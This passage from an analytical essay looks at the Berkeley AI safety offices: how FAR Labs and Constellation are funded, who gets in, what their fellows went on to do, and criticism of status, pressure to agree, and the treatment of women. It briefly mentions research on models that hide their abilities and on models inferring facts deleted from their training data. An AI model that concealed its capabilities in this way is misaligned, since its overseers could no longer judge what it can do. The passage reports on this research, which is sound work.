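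The call tied membership to active work on AI safety, either technical or in governance, or on related activities such as advocacy, fundraising and field-building. Goldhaber also wanted the space to welcome "many viewpoints". At Lightcone, good standing among effective altruists had counted for a lot. It may still have mattered at FAR Labs, because FAR AI didn't publish how it would choose between two qualified applicants.

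FAR Labs filled quickly, reaching about 40 members, the bottom of its target range, by 1 December. It has hardly grown since. When FAR AI advertised for a *Co-working Space Manager* in autumn 2025, it said over 40 people worked there. Constellation kept expanding over a similar period. When an office stays the same size, applicants mostly have to wait for somebody to leave.

### Dues and grants

Goldhaber wrote that FAR Labs ran at cost or at a slight loss and was aiming for "a fully member supported office and community space". Members' dues would cover the office's daily costs, and grants would pay for programmes, outside visitors and workshops.

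Open Philanthropy supported FAR Labs from the start. Good Ventures records a first award of $280,000 for the office and a later one of $1.7 million over three years. The notice of the second award is undated, but it mentions support in March 2023, which was apparently the first award.

Spread evenly over 36 months, the second grant is about $47,200 a month. With 40 members, this works out as follows:

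$1,700,000 ÷ 36 months ÷ 40 members ≈ $1,180 per member per month

With 50 members it would be about $940. The figure for 40 members is almost the same as the Lightcone Offices' cost per member. So if FAR Labs costs about as much per person to run, the grant alone could pay for every member's desk and meals, without any dues.

FAR AI charges dues, so either the grant pays for much besides desks or the desks are cheaper than they would be without it. Visitors can't account for much of the grant. FAR AI's *2024 Year in Review* (2024) reports more than 1,000 visitor-days that year. At Lightcone's cost of about $55 per member per working day, hosting them would have cost about $55,000, or a tenth of one year's share of the grant. Workshops, residencies and their organisers' salaries could plausibly use up the rest, but FAR AI hasn't published a breakdown.

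Salaries are also hard to assign to just one of the two budgets. FAR AI offered its new manager $90,000 to $125,000 a year, or about $190 to $260 a month for each of 40 members. The manager orders the catering and deals with the cleaners, which dues ought to cover, but also coordinates visitor programmes and sets up events, which Goldhaber had assigned to grants. Whether the office breaks even depends partly on how FAR AI divides that salary.

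Dues may well pay for the desks, but FAR Labs as a whole has relied on a large grant from one funder, so its aim of supporting itself is realistic only in a narrow sense. Visitors are most at risk if the grant ends, because FAR AI could probably keep the office open by raising its prices but would find it much harder to keep hosting them for free.

Even if members' dues covered all of FAR Labs' costs, donors would still support it indirectly, because the organisations known to have worked there are funded largely by grants and donations and would pay their dues out of them. Charging does shift the decision to each organisation, which has to judge whether the desks are worth more to it than another use of the money.

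FAR AI doesn't list its current prices on its *Programs* page, where it describes longer memberships only as "priced to cover operational costs". As a rough comparison, Mox, a coworking space in San Francisco, charges $3,200 a month for a private office for four and $800 for each further person, with subsidised meals. FAR Labs provides lunch and dinner every day. A membership price that covered its costs would probably be between $800 and $1,200 a month. An organisation can include that in a grant application, but it is a serious expense for someone living on savings while they work.

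### Getting in now

People apply to work at FAR Labs through a form linked from FAR AI's general contact page. Both individuals and organisations can apply for membership. Visitors can stay for up to four weeks without paying. This suits someone in Berkeley for a conference or a short collaboration, whereas Constellation's visiting fellows come for at least three months.

The 1,000 visitor-days in 2024 amount to about four visitors on an average working day, or 50 people each staying the full four weeks. The total counts participants in FAR AI's own residencies and retreats, so fewer people will have come through the form alone. FAR AI doesn't publish how many people apply or how many it turns down.

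At the end of 2024, FAR AI also offered an option between visiting and membership. It invited "select Bay Area researchers and technologists" to work part-time from the office and attend its events as community collaborators, who applied through a separate form. This may be the most useful of the three routes for a local engineer who is thinking of moving into AI safety, because it doesn't require leaving their current job.

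FAR AI described the occupants of FAR Labs in 2025 only as researchers, practitioners and safety advocates, and there is no known public list of resident organisations for 2025 or 2026. MATS may no longer need desks there because it has its own space from summer 2026.

FAR AI had about 12 staff in late 2023, when the office had 40 members. Two years later it had more than 30 staff, while the number of people in the office had barely grown. Some staff may work elsewhere, but if most of them work at FAR Labs, FAR AI has taken over much of the space it once offered to others. The pressure on space is likely to increase. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), FAR AI announced plans to expand its research team from 15 people to more than 30 within a year and to support at least 20 fellows annually, though it didn't say where they would work.

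### Seminars and public events

The main regular event is a weekly seminar, usually on Wednesdays. Speakers in 2024 included Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research. Rohin Shah, Anca Dragan and Sam Bowman spoke in a series for people who lead safety work at the large AI companies. In early 2025, according to FAR AI's *2025 Q1* (2025), Fabien Roger of Anthropic presented research on getting a model to reveal abilities it is trying to hide. Later that year the programme expanded to include policy. Aaron Scher of MIRI proposed a treaty to stop the development of superintelligence, and Siméon Campos of SaferAI, a French nonprofit, discussed the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

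FAR AI streams the seminar and publishes recordings, so a researcher in another city can follow at least part of it, though how much is uncertain. The session list on *FAR Seminar* has 21 talks between February 2024 and October 2025, which is almost 90 weeks. It includes Roger's talk but not those by Nanda, Shlegeris, Shah, Dragan and Bowman. FAR AI may have posted some of these elsewhere, but someone attending in person could have heard perhaps four times as many talks as the list contains, and asked questions over dinner afterwards.

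The office also hosts occasional events. In early 2025 these included a mixer for women in AI safety, with about 35 guests, and a workshop on auditing held with GovAI, a research centre for AI policy.

Some newer events are meant for people outside the field. FAR Labs and Ai Salon, a discussion group founded in San Francisco, started a trial series of moderated dinner conversations. Ai Salon's *Communication Gaps in AI Safety* drew 20 people to discuss why arguments about extinction often fail to reach the public, and *The Risks of Emotional Reliance at Scale* drew 19 and had a waiting list. The organisers choose guests by the interest and passion they show in their answers to registration questions, so people without contacts can get in. Each dinner has only 20 places, so the series reaches very few people.

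The series has also covered a subject that is awkward for its host. Ai Salon's *The AI Safety Funding Landscape* asked participants whether money from effective altruists and longtermists favours certain research agendas, and which groups it overlooks. Both known grants to FAR Labs came from the largest such funder. Hosting the discussion cost FAR AI little more than dinner, but the choice of topic suggests that FAR AI was not anxious to protect its funder.

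In 2026 FAR Labs held a public event, *Who Gets a Say in AI?*, whose organisers wrote that the field "talks largely to itself". Jamie Joyce presented a draft AI bill for an hour in the morning. Guests with a pass could arrive at nine, have a bagel and work among the members for the rest of the day without applying for a desk.

### Who hears about the office

Goldhaber's open call went to two forums whose readers mostly knew about AI safety already, so on its own it would reach much the same circles as word of the Lightcone Offices did. FAR AI's workshops could spread word of the office further, because they are aimed at machine learning researchers, many of whom have never worked on safety. More than 140 researchers came to one in New Orleans in December 2023, just before NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences. FAR AI then held others in Vienna and the Bay Area. Two years after New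 Orleans, over 300 people attended one in San Diego, its largest yet, according to Gleave's talk *AI in 2025*.

These workshops let FAR AI reach people who don't read LessWrong, and its contact page puts the form for working at FAR Labs next to the one for attending events. Researchers who first learn of FAR AI through its scientific work might then ask about a visit, though there are no figures for how many have. Many attendees already have offices at a university or company, and those who live far from Berkeley have little use for a permanent desk there. The free four-week stay suits them better, so the workshops have probably brought in more visitors than members.

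FAR AI's grants reach a similar group. FAR AI distributes $12 million from Coefficient Giving to academics and independent researchers, and the four recipients it names work at Berkeley, Santa Barbara, the University of Maryland and ETH Zurich. Because FAR AI has little time to evaluate proposals, it considers only researchers nominated by experts with a strong record. These experts may know many people outside the EA movement, but a researcher none of them knows can't get a grant this way. The office's application form doesn't require a nomination.

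The combination also means that FAR AI can offer an independent researcher at FAR Labs a desk, a collaboration, a job or a grant, while competing with some resident organisations for staff and for Coefficient Giving's money. Redwood was in much the same position when it ran Constellation. Paying dues gives members some independence from FAR AI, but less if they hope that it will hire them or that one of its experts will nominate them for a grant.

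## What newcomers gained from the offices, and who could not get in

The rules for getting into FAR Labs and Constellation matter only if people learn things there that they couldn't easily learn elsewhere. A researcher in a shared office might overhear a colleague struggling with a problem that someone else has already solved, or get an opinion on a half-formed idea in ten minutes. Colleagues can share drafts months before publishing them, and someone at lunch may know the person who ran a similar experiment. Constellation's May 2025 call for applicants, *Apply to Visiting Fellows at Constellation due June 13*, describes people mentioning their work over lunch, getting an idea or an offer of help, and soon "working on something together".

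Some economists use the term "initiation costs" for whatever stops one person from approaching another, such as not knowing whom to ask or being afraid of looking foolish. Someone with ten years in AI safety can message a friend, but a newcomer doesn't know who the experts are, and the experts may have no reason to reply. An office that seats newcomers and experts together should therefore help the newcomers most.

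### Evidence from other buildings

People who choose to sit near each other often have something in common already, so it is hard to tell what effect sitting together has. Roche, Oettl and Catalini (2023), in *Proximate (Co-)Working*, avoided this problem by studying a large American coworking building where managers gave vacant rooms to start-ups from a waiting list. The 251 start-ups that rented offices there between August 2014 and January 2017 therefore had little control over their neighbours. The economists measured the walking distance between the rooms of 10,840 pairs of start-ups on the same floor, then checked whether one start-up in a pair began using a web tool, such as an error tracker, that the other already used.

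Start-ups within 20 metres of each other were 2.5 percentage points more likely to pick up a tool this way. Beyond 20 metres, sharing a floor did not help unless the route between the rooms passed through a kitchen or other common area, which extended the effect to about 30 metres. Neighbours had no influence when a start-up had few tools to choose from, and the most when it had many or was adopting a kind it had never used.

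The building also held a Friday lunch for about 250 people. Neighbours were more likely to attend the same lunches, and the effect on tools was largest among start-ups that attended together but differed in, for instance, their market or existing technology.

All of these start-ups already had a room in the building, so the study can't show what people outside were missing. Picking a web tool is also much simpler than judging which research problem deserves a year of work. The findings on distance and meals probably carry over better. Constellation has seven floors, and if knowledge spreads there as it did among the start-ups, a fellow will learn little from most of the building except at lunch, dinner and seminars. The result for dissimilar pairs is also a reason to give desks to people from other fields.

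A study of Paris laboratories is closer to the case of AI safety because it concerns scientific research. France banned asbestos in public buildings in 1996, and removing it from the Jussieu campus forced laboratories to move in five waves over 17 years, often at short notice and with little say in where they went. *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity* (Catalini, 2018) compared pairs of laboratories before and after the moves. Becoming neighbours raised the likelihood of joint research 3.5 times. Most of the increase came from pairs that would otherwise have had trouble finding each other, for example because they went to different conferences.

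Moving apart again did not significantly reduce collaboration. Matt Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, uses this study to argue that working near each other matters a great deal for starting a relationship but much less for keeping it going. If he is right, a stay of a few months could give a visitor much of what a permanent member gets. Catalini also cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues in which putting scientists from one university in a room together for 90 minutes made them 75 per cent more likely to apply jointly for a grant. Catalini suspects, though, that short meetings transfer less knowledge than the long periods he studied.

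Proximity had mixed effects on research quality. Neighbouring laboratories were 1.36 times more likely to produce a paper in the top quarter by citations, but they also took on more weak projects, presumably because working together was so easy. Their topics and citations grew more alike, which could reflect either learning or conformity. During the moves, laboratories did more research internally and less with others overall.

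The Paris scientists already had jobs, equipment and research programmes. A student with none of these has less to offer a neighbour, so the figure of 3.5 probably applies better to an established academic visiting Constellation than to a junior fellow.

### What fellows did next

Constellation's main evidence for its programmes is the jobs people got afterwards. It reports that over 80 per cent of the first Astra fellows, who came in early 2024, now work full-time in AI safety. Their employers include Redwood, the large AI companies, the British government's AI Security Institute and METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. Constellation also used this figure to advertise the rounds that began in January and September 2026. It does not publish the number of fellows or a breakdown by employer, so outsiders cannot tell how many went to AI companies.

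The figure is also hard to interpret without knowing what the fellows would have done otherwise. Astra picks people who want to work in the field and can already program well or know a lot about AI risk. If 60 per cent of them would have found such jobs anyway, the programme changed the outcome for about one fellow in five, which would still be useful but much less impressive than 80 per cent. A fairer test would compare the last applicants Constellation accepted with the first it rejected, who were probably about as able. No such comparison is known.

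Some fellows do describe a direct link. Michael Chen worked with METR during Astra and joined its policy team straight afterwards. Aryan Bhatt worked under Buck Shlegeris and says Shlegeris taught him a lot about doing good research. Bhatt now runs a team at Redwood. Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean began writing a scenario about the near future of AI with Daniel Kokotajlo, which became *AI 2027*. They went on to co-found the AI Futures Project. Bhatt, Lifland and Dean now mentor Astra fellows.

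These accounts are more convincing than the percentage because they name the person or organisation that made the difference. For Chen and Bhatt, though, Astra was also a long job trial. Constellation tells applicants that it expects many fellows to join participating organisations. After working with someone for three months, an employer knows far more about them than they would from an interview, which helps a newcomer with few credentials whether or not the newcomer learned much.

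### Papers and testimonials

In *Network & Research*, Constellation makes the bolder claim that some papers "only exist because their authors met at Constellation". It features four papers beside this sentence without saying which ones it means, and it says others merely benefited from advice. One of the four, *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, found that adjusting as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of what a language model gains from full fine-tuning (further training for particular tasks). Its abstract doesn't mention how the authors met, as abstracts rarely do, so the main evidence is Constellation's own statement.

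The connection is clearer for *Connecting the Dots* (2024), which Constellation doesn't feature there. Three of its authors did the work during an Astra Fellowship, and the paper lists Constellation as an affiliation alongside Anthropic and three universities. The researchers fine-tuned a language model on the distances between an unnamed "City 50337" and well-known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model identified the city as Paris and could answer questions about its food, though no single training example contained the answer. This suggests that a model might still infer a dangerous fact from hints after the fact is deleted from its training data.

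The fellowship therefore supported a substantial piece of research. The paper is weaker evidence for the value of chance meetings over lunch, because Astra deliberately matches fellows with mentors. Owain Evans, one of the paper's contacts for correspondence, was an Astra mentor that winter.

Sam Marks, another co-author, now works at Anthropic. In a testimonial for Constellation, he calls talking to safety researchers there "an essential part of how I formed my views" on how AI could cause harm and which research should come first. He also says it gave him a network that has been valuable for his career. His testimonial is useful because he says what he learned, and researchers seldom explain at length in their papers why they chose one problem over others.

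Most of the other praise is vaguer. Gabriel Wu, who directed Harvard's AI safety student group, told Constellation that he had probably never learned so much about any topic in four weeks. Lionel Levine, a mathematician at Cornell, said on Constellation's home page that it was the only place he had been that felt like a team of very clever people giving their all to something meaningful, but he doesn't mention anything he learned there. Bhatt praises Constellation's density of talent, but he works for the laboratory that founded it.

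Constellation chose all of these quotations, and people who had a dull or lonely stay are unlikely to appear on its website. It also tells donors on the fundraising site Every.org that many researchers have reported better work or a change of direction, but it gives no number. Scott Alexander, however, recommended Constellation on his own blog, Astral Codex Ten, calling it "a great place to work and meet people" in *Open Thread 382*. He sometimes worked there with the *AI 2027* team, so he was describing it as an insider. His post also told a large general readership about the fellowship.

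### What Pace saw at the Lightcone Offices

Ben Pace had helped run one of the offices, which makes his doubts about it a useful corrective. In a message that Lightcone published, he wrote that he thought few new projects had come from collaborations there, except between people who already had a long history together. If he was right, the office mainly helped old acquaintances do more together, and newcomers gained less than the theory predicts.

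His impression doesn't necessarily conflict with the Paris study. A hundred members form 4,950 pairs. If one pair of strangers in 5,000 would start a project in a given year without sharing an office, the members would start about one such project a year, and an effect as large as the one in Paris would raise this to three or four. Someone walking around the building would still think very little was happening. The office had also been open for only about 17 months when he wrote, and because he was counting projects, he would have missed a conversation that saved someone a month of wasted work.

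Pace offered two explanations. The office was only part of people's lives, since they mostly socialised elsewhere, and he felt that members didn't expect one another to become great. He had hoped for songs, stories and in-jokes about the place, which he took as signs that people cared about it, but soon after it opened he felt that nobody would commit to it that fully. This is a demanding standard for an office, since many university departments are productive without having their own songs.

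Pace thought Lightcone was investing heavily in the SERI MATS scholars, as the programme called its participants, relative to how much of its culture and ways of thinking they absorbed. At the office's normal cost, a desk and meals for two and a half months came to roughly $2,900 per scholar. That is cheap if the stay changes a career, but it is a lot to spend on someone Lightcone would not have chosen under the stricter selection Pace wanted. His complaint was about how Lightcone chose people, and it doesn't show whether the scholars benefited, because he didn't follow up what they did later.

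He also complained that anyone in alignment who showed "any intelligent thought" was soon treated as a great researcher for newcomers to learn from, when by his count fewer than a dozen people had done really great work. He thought newcomers should mostly think for themselves. Newcomers who can easily meet experts at an office can also easily pick up their mistakes, which are hard for a newcomer to notice.

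### Students and junior researchers

Astra's stipend removes much of the financial barrier for people early in their careers, but the residence requirement is harder to overcome. A student may have to interrupt a degree for the five months, and an employee may have to resign with no promise of a job afterwards. Someone in Nairobi or São Paulo would have to move even for the London option, and the New Yorker in finance whose friend wrote to Lightcone in 2021 would probably still have to choose between the work and his home.

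Visas further limit who can take part. For the empirical stream, Constellation supports J-1 exchange visitor visas. It also supports foreign students already in the United States on F-1 visas, who can use the work periods those visas allow if their university's visa official approves. Neither route obviously suits a foreign engineer whose work visa depends on another employer. Timing can also be a problem. For the round that began on 5 January 2026, Constellation sent acceptances on 6 November, leaving applicants abroad two months to get a visa and arrange the move.

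Constellation doesn't require previous experience in AI safety, but it warns that some mentors prefer fellows with advanced knowledge of safety and machine learning and "strong research taste" (good judgement about which questions are worth pursuing). Marks credits conversations at Constellation with shaping his views on research taste. Newcomers may therefore need some of what people learn at the office to get in, particularly with the most demanding mentors.

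First-hand accounts of rejection rarely name the programme. The most detailed is *The Cost of a Closed Loop*, by a pseudonymous product designer who works on AI and animal welfare. A year and a half before writing it, she hadn't heard of AI safety. A hackathon led to a fellowship, where she had an idea for a product, which she built and gave talks about. One organisation then turned her down three times in nine months while describing her product in material for funders, and later asked her to volunteer as a graphic designer, though she isn't one. An introductory technical course told her to take its non-technical version first, but that course rejected her two days later.

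She blames selection by referral, arguing that people tend to recommend candidates of their own gender, so a movement that is about 70 per cent male will keep choosing men. She counted two women among the 31 technical employees of one organisation and two among the 12 fellows of a programme that had rejected her.

Her account gives only one side, and the organisations can't respond because she doesn't name them. They may not include any of the Berkeley offices. But she had entered the field without contacts and got stuck at the next stage, when programmes compared her with people who had stronger recommendations. Constellation's preference for referees from its own network could hold back other newcomers in the same way. It encourages women and people from underrepresented minorities to apply for its Visiting Fellowship, but hasn't published how many get in.

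In *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, an undergraduate who had done some machine learning research on security describes applying for many fellowships and summer research positions and getting none. One reader replied that people could help more if the student shared a CV and said which programmes had rejected them and at what stage. Without those details, readers can't tell whether the cause was a weak application, a lack of contacts or bad luck.

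Bad luck may well explain some rejections. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, last updated in September 2026, reports hundreds of rejections for every fellowship that runs. At those odds, programmes will reject many capable people even if they ignore personal connections. The paper offers organisations template letters that point unsuccessful applicants towards other ways to learn. Such a letter costs almost nothing and could help most newcomers more than another ten desks in Berkeley would.

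### Established academics

A professor from another field can often afford the stay, since anyone on paid leave already has a salary and Constellation's Visiting Fellowship covers the main costs. Being there in person is harder, because Constellation doesn't let visiting fellows take part remotely. A professor could do the fellowship during a sabbatical, but hardly while teaching a term in another city.

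The requirement to work full-time on AI safety or something closely related excludes more people. It rules out a mathematician who is still finding out whether the field has problems worth their time, or who plans to give it only a day a week. Astra accepts people from other fields, but it is for those who want to move into AI safety full-time or start an organisation. A tenured professor would have to take five months off and work under a mentor who might be much younger. Constellation encourages people who are unsure about their fit to apply to either programme, so it may be flexible in practice.

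Shorter visits suit academics better. They can attend a workshop at Constellation or stay at FAR Labs for up to four weeks free of charge, and the statistical physicist who visited ARC benefited a good deal from two weeks there. The Paris results are encouraging for such visits, since academics from distant fields were the least likely to meet safety researchers otherwise, and distance mattered less once they had met.

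The most eminent newcomers don't need a shared office. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal in 2026 and announced that he would leave to work on AI safety at OpenAI, according to BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math’s highest prize*. His reputation let him bypass the selection process, but he is still moving to San Francisco.

### What people could learn without a desk

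Much of the knowledge is available to people outside Berkeley. Anyone can read *Connecting the Dots* and download its code, and *AI 2027* is free online. Constellation no longer plans to run MLAB, its old course for programmers, but people can still request the curriculum.

In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2024) told other mathematicians at the Newton Institute in Cambridge, England, about research directions that might help align future AI systems. His Cornell lecture notes are also on the reading list for *Mathematics for AI Safety*, a graduate course at the Fields Academy in Toronto, along with notes from professors at Toronto and Harvard. Students there can study formal verification and decision theory for a term without going to Berkeley. Levine may have learned some of this material at Constellation, but there is no direct evidence that he did, and the Toronto and Harvard notes show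 that universities are now producing such material themselves.

Courses and papers are less useful for finding out which experiments failed, who is about to publish on the same question, or whether an idea is worth six months of work. For that, people need someone to talk to, but they don't necessarily need a desk in the same office. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) thanks audiences at Constellation and the London Initiative for Safe AI for their comments during talks. Geodesic Research, the group behind the paper, has its legal home at another organisation, Meridian Cambridge, and used a British government computing cluster. A talk gave the group feedback from Constellation's researchers with very little effort on either side, but a group that nobody there had heard of would have found it harder to get an audience.

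## Whether the offices concentrated status and access to funders

Several people in the field have argued that the offices made personal connections matter more. They have made four claims: that a place in an office became a sign of status, that members deferred to the senior people around them, that funders favoured work they could see for themselves, and that private conversation replaced published research. Any of these could be true without the rest, and some have better evidence than others.

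### A desk as a mark of rank

In the list of worries Lightcone published when it closed its offices, Habryka wrote that inner-circle dynamics had become "a lot worse" as Lightcone and Constellation appeared and more money and status entered the community. He considered himself well connected, yet he had begun to worry about being left out of some important group. He feared that by founding the Lightcone Offices he had entrenched a hierarchy that "wasn't very grounded in things I actually care about".

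Habryka controlled admission to one of the two offices, so people without that control may well have worried more than he did. But he was describing his own feelings, and he blamed the money as well as the offices. The FTX Future Fund was spending heavily that year, and people would probably have competed for its attention even if everyone had worked from home.

The community also had a hierarchy long before it had shared offices. *Something about Status Ladders in Berkeley*, an anonymous LessWrong post, describes two months the writer spent around the offices of MIRI and CFAR in early 2017. The writer saw "a very clear pecking order", which some people took part in while claiming to be above it. Three or four times, when the writer voiced unease about a well-regarded person, listeners asked "Why do you think that?" as if the writer must be wrong. The account is hard to check because the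 writer gave few specifics and changed a quarter of the personal details to avoid recognition. The writer also called the experience largely positive.

One reader of that post suggested that such a ladder can form without anyone wanting it. An event has room for only so many people, and a person can keep up with only so many friends. An organiser writing a guest list thinks of the tenth friend before the hundredth, and may forget the hundredth after meeting somebody new. People near the edge notice this and start working to stay in. Another reader, who had also felt unwelcome in Berkeley, wondered whether people there were half-consciously keeping numbers down. That reader could see a case for doing so but wanted people to be honest about it.

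Offices face the same limit more strictly, because a person either has access or doesn't. FAR Labs has hardly grown since late 2023, so getting a desk there depends partly on lucky timing, but outsiders may read it as a judgement of the applicant's quality.

An office has an advantage over a circle of friends because whoever runs it can publish the rules. A participant in the 2017 discussion thought hierarchies were probably unavoidable, but that a community could change what earned status and how openly the system worked. By that standard, Constellation's application programmes are an improvement on the invitations of 2022, but its choice of long-term members is still about as opaque as before.

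Demand has also grown faster than space. Constellation has roughly doubled its floor area since 2023, but applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years, according to *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a late 2025 article in Transformer, which is mainly funded by Coefficient Giving. MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Constellation advertises that it hosts "some of the world's most influential and capable thought leaders", and describes its events as "getting the right people in the same room". These descriptions may be accurate, but they encourage people to treat admission as a credential.

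Pursuing that credential takes time. One critic of advice on getting ahead in EA compared the advice to a generic guide to social climbing. The critic pointed out that a person who learns all the Berkeley manners may be neglecting the mathematics they need for their research.

### The Omega critique

The most specific complaints about Constellation come from Omega, an anonymous group that posted a critique of Redwood in March 2023. The group had talked to current and former Redwood staff and to people who had spent time in and around the office, and it left out details that might identify anyone. Readers could add their own experiences through an anonymous form. The group estimated that the post took at least 50 hours of work. Its main writer, who had no technical background, later admitted to not checking some contributions thoroughly enough, partly for lack of time.

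Omega then revised the post several times in five days. It deleted a complaint about flirting after learning that the incident had not happened at Constellation, and made clear that none of the complaints about atmosphere concerned Lightcone. It also withdrew its claim that Redwood was better funded than any other nonprofit laboratory Open Philanthropy supported, after a reader pointed to a larger 2017 grant to OpenAI, which was still a nonprofit then. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, thought the post underrated Buck Shlegeris as a researcher, and some of the post's contributors changed their minds about him.

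Omega deserves credit for making these corrections, which many critics would have refused to make. The first version contained mistakes about things readers could look up or happened to know, but few readers could have corrected its passages about what people had said in private.

Nate Thomas, then Redwood's chief executive, replied that he shared many of the concerns. He thought Redwood's worst mistake was growing too quickly, and he felt bad that some staff had an unexpectedly bad experience as a result. He defended the research more firmly. Redwood had also told Omega privately that it disagreed with the claim that its leaders did not see work culture or diversity as a priority. One reader was surprised that Thomas, who had seen the post in advance, did not respond to the section on conflicts of interest with funders.

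Another anonymous user objected that people have a right to face their accusers and that Omega had mixed facts with gossip. The user asked Omega to disclose its members' funding and affiliations, and suggested that a small panel of trusted people could check the credentials and interests of anonymous critics. A reader pointed out that the objector had opened a throwaway account just to criticise a pseudonym. The reader thought this suggested that people were more afraid of speaking openly than they had realised, which supported Omega's decision to stay anonymous. The objector saw no inconsistency and offered to be verified if somebody set up a process.

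The panel was a sensible idea because it could have told readers, for example, whether any of Omega's members were competing with Redwood for grants. Without it, Omega's counts are best read as a record of some people's complaints, and they can't show how common those experiences were.

### Pressure to agree

About ten people, five of them Constellation members, told Omega that they felt pressure at Constellation to conform or defer to others, for instance in conversations over lunch, and felt less free than they would have liked. When a reader called Larks questioned this claim, Omega agreed that the evidence was "a bit fuzzy" and described the pressure as a feeling that you had to behave as you thought the funders and senior leaders wanted in order to fit in. Omega believed the problem was worse at Constellation than at the Lightcone Offices or Open Philanthropy's own offices, where people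 could more easily say what they liked.

There is no known count of Constellation's members in early 2023. If it had about as many as the Lightcone Offices, five people would be roughly one in twenty. But Omega did not survey the people in the building. Unhappy people may have sought Omega out, which would make the problem look more common than it was, and others may have felt the same pressure but never heard of Omega.

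The hope of getting a job or a grant could create such pressure. Omega had heard of trial periods at Redwood lasting as long as four months, and some of the people on them found the uncertainty stressful. Someone hoping for a permanent job has a good reason not to contradict a Redwood manager at lunch. An independent researcher whose grant is up for renewal might be just as careful around a grantmaker, even one who would welcome disagreement.

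Newcomers could learn the ranking before they entered an office. Omega described a speaker at a machine learning camp in Berkeley in the winter of 2022–2023 who believed that only Paul Christiano had a good research agenda, and that Christiano sent all his ideas to Redwood. The speaker told participants to aim for a job at Redwood, or at ARC if they were clever enough, and added that they weren't. Omega's account is secondhand and concerns only one speaker, but a student who believed the speaker would arrive at Constellation already inclined to defer.

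However, people can come to share opinions without sharing an office. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe an "epistemic community", a group with common values and common ways of producing knowledge. They argue that the community's recruitment and research reinforce each other, and they study this in four settings, none of which is an office: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They illustrate their argument with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job at a technology company, absorbing the community's outlook without ever visiting Berkeley.

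Many of Constellation's members had read the same posts before they arrived, which makes it harder to blame the office for their agreement. Ahmed and colleagues also emphasise that members of the community have dispersed widely through industry, universities and policy organisations. An office could strengthen views people already hold, but a study of forums and papers can't measure that.

In *aog's Shortform*, the LessWrong user aog suspects that people's views on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can) come more from social networks and popular writing than from independent reasoning. Aog describes a cluster of people around Constellation, Redwood, METR and Anthropic who favour practical safety techniques and cooperation with AI companies, but notes that they disagree on many important questions. One commenter replied that Google DeepMind's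 safety researchers were at least as close to the Constellation cluster as Anthropic's were, and that Anthropic as a whole had very different beliefs. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so if the commenter is right, people can arrive at similar views while working far from Constellation.

People can also spend time at Constellation and keep unusual views. Aog's main example of an independent intellectual culture is Epoch AI, which the post associates with long AGI timelines and optimism about alignment. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, has been a visiting fellow at Constellation. But he already had his own organisation, and a junior fellow looking for a first job would find it harder to disagree.

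A 2026 dispute shows that the worry has outlasted the early offices. *Survey of AI safety* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a summit for leaders in the field that February. A reader called Jan complained that the organisers had chosen guests partly for holding "EA/Constellation/Trajan House" views. (Trajan House is an office building in Oxford used by EA organisations.) In Jan's account, organisers invite people who broadly agree, recommend memos by prominent members of the same group, poll the guests, and then present the result as what leaders in AI safety think. Jan guessed that the guests represented about 30 per cent of thinking in the field.

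An organiser accepted that the guests had been selected for concern about existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than Jan implied. The organisers soon began ranking memos by attendees' votes, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading any. A third participant replied that this missed the point, because several groups outside the Constellation cluster also worry about existential risk, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. The participant suggested checking whether the organisers had invited each group's few fiercest critics, and guessed that the summit would get a middling score.

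The survey gives mixed evidence of conformity. Respondents put the chance of human extinction or permanent loss of control before 2100 at anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent, with the middle half between 14 and 50. People under strong pressure to agree would be unlikely to differ so much on the field's central question. They agreed far more about timing, with the middle half expecting an even chance of AGI by a date between 2031 and 2036. Another reader compared this with a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which the corresponding answers ran from about 2045 to beyond 2120, although the question there was about complete automation, a stricter standard. Selection could explain much of the gap, since people who expect AGI in a century rarely go into AI safety.

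Jan's complaint is about invitations to one event, and the respondents didn't all work at Constellation. A better test of the office would be to survey visiting fellows on their views when they arrive and again when they leave, and to survey a similar group elsewhere for comparison. This would take little effort because Constellation takes a new group every quarter. The survey would need a question about reasons, since fellows who changed their minds might have heard a good argument or might have wanted to fit in.

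### How women were treated

Between five and ten people, two or three of them Constellation members, told Omega that others saw them more as potential partners than as colleagues, both inside and outside the office. They also worried that the people running such offices paid little attention to the problem. Several others said they felt uncomfortable visiting Constellation because of its work culture and its lack of women and people from racial minorities. Omega knew of at least four people who had left Redwood, considered leaving or turned down work there because of its culture and lack of diversity.

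Omega acknowledged that the wider community made this worse, because friends, partners and colleagues overlapped so much in the Bay Area. It also pointed out that technical AI safety was even more male than software engineering, which was not Redwood's doing. But an office can make such behaviour harder on the recipient, because avoiding an admirer at Constellation might mean giving up a desk, lunches and introductions rather than just parties.

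Rank can also make people reluctant to complain. The anonymous writer of 2017 wrote in a comment that somebody had seemed sexually threatening, though the writer could not tell whether the feeling meant anything. People who heard about this unease treated it as a mistake whose cause they should find. Omega recommended both formal and informal ways to raise complaints. A user who shared *Critiques of Redwood Research* on LessWrong pointed out that Redwood had an anonymous feedback form in 2023. A form run by Redwood would have given limited reassurance to a member with a complaint about one of its leaders.

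These numbers are small and come from unnamed people, and Omega had to withdraw one item. Five people having such an experience would still be serious in an office of any size, and a reader doesn't need the exact rate to think Constellation should have had a trusted person to hear complaints.

### Grantmakers in the building

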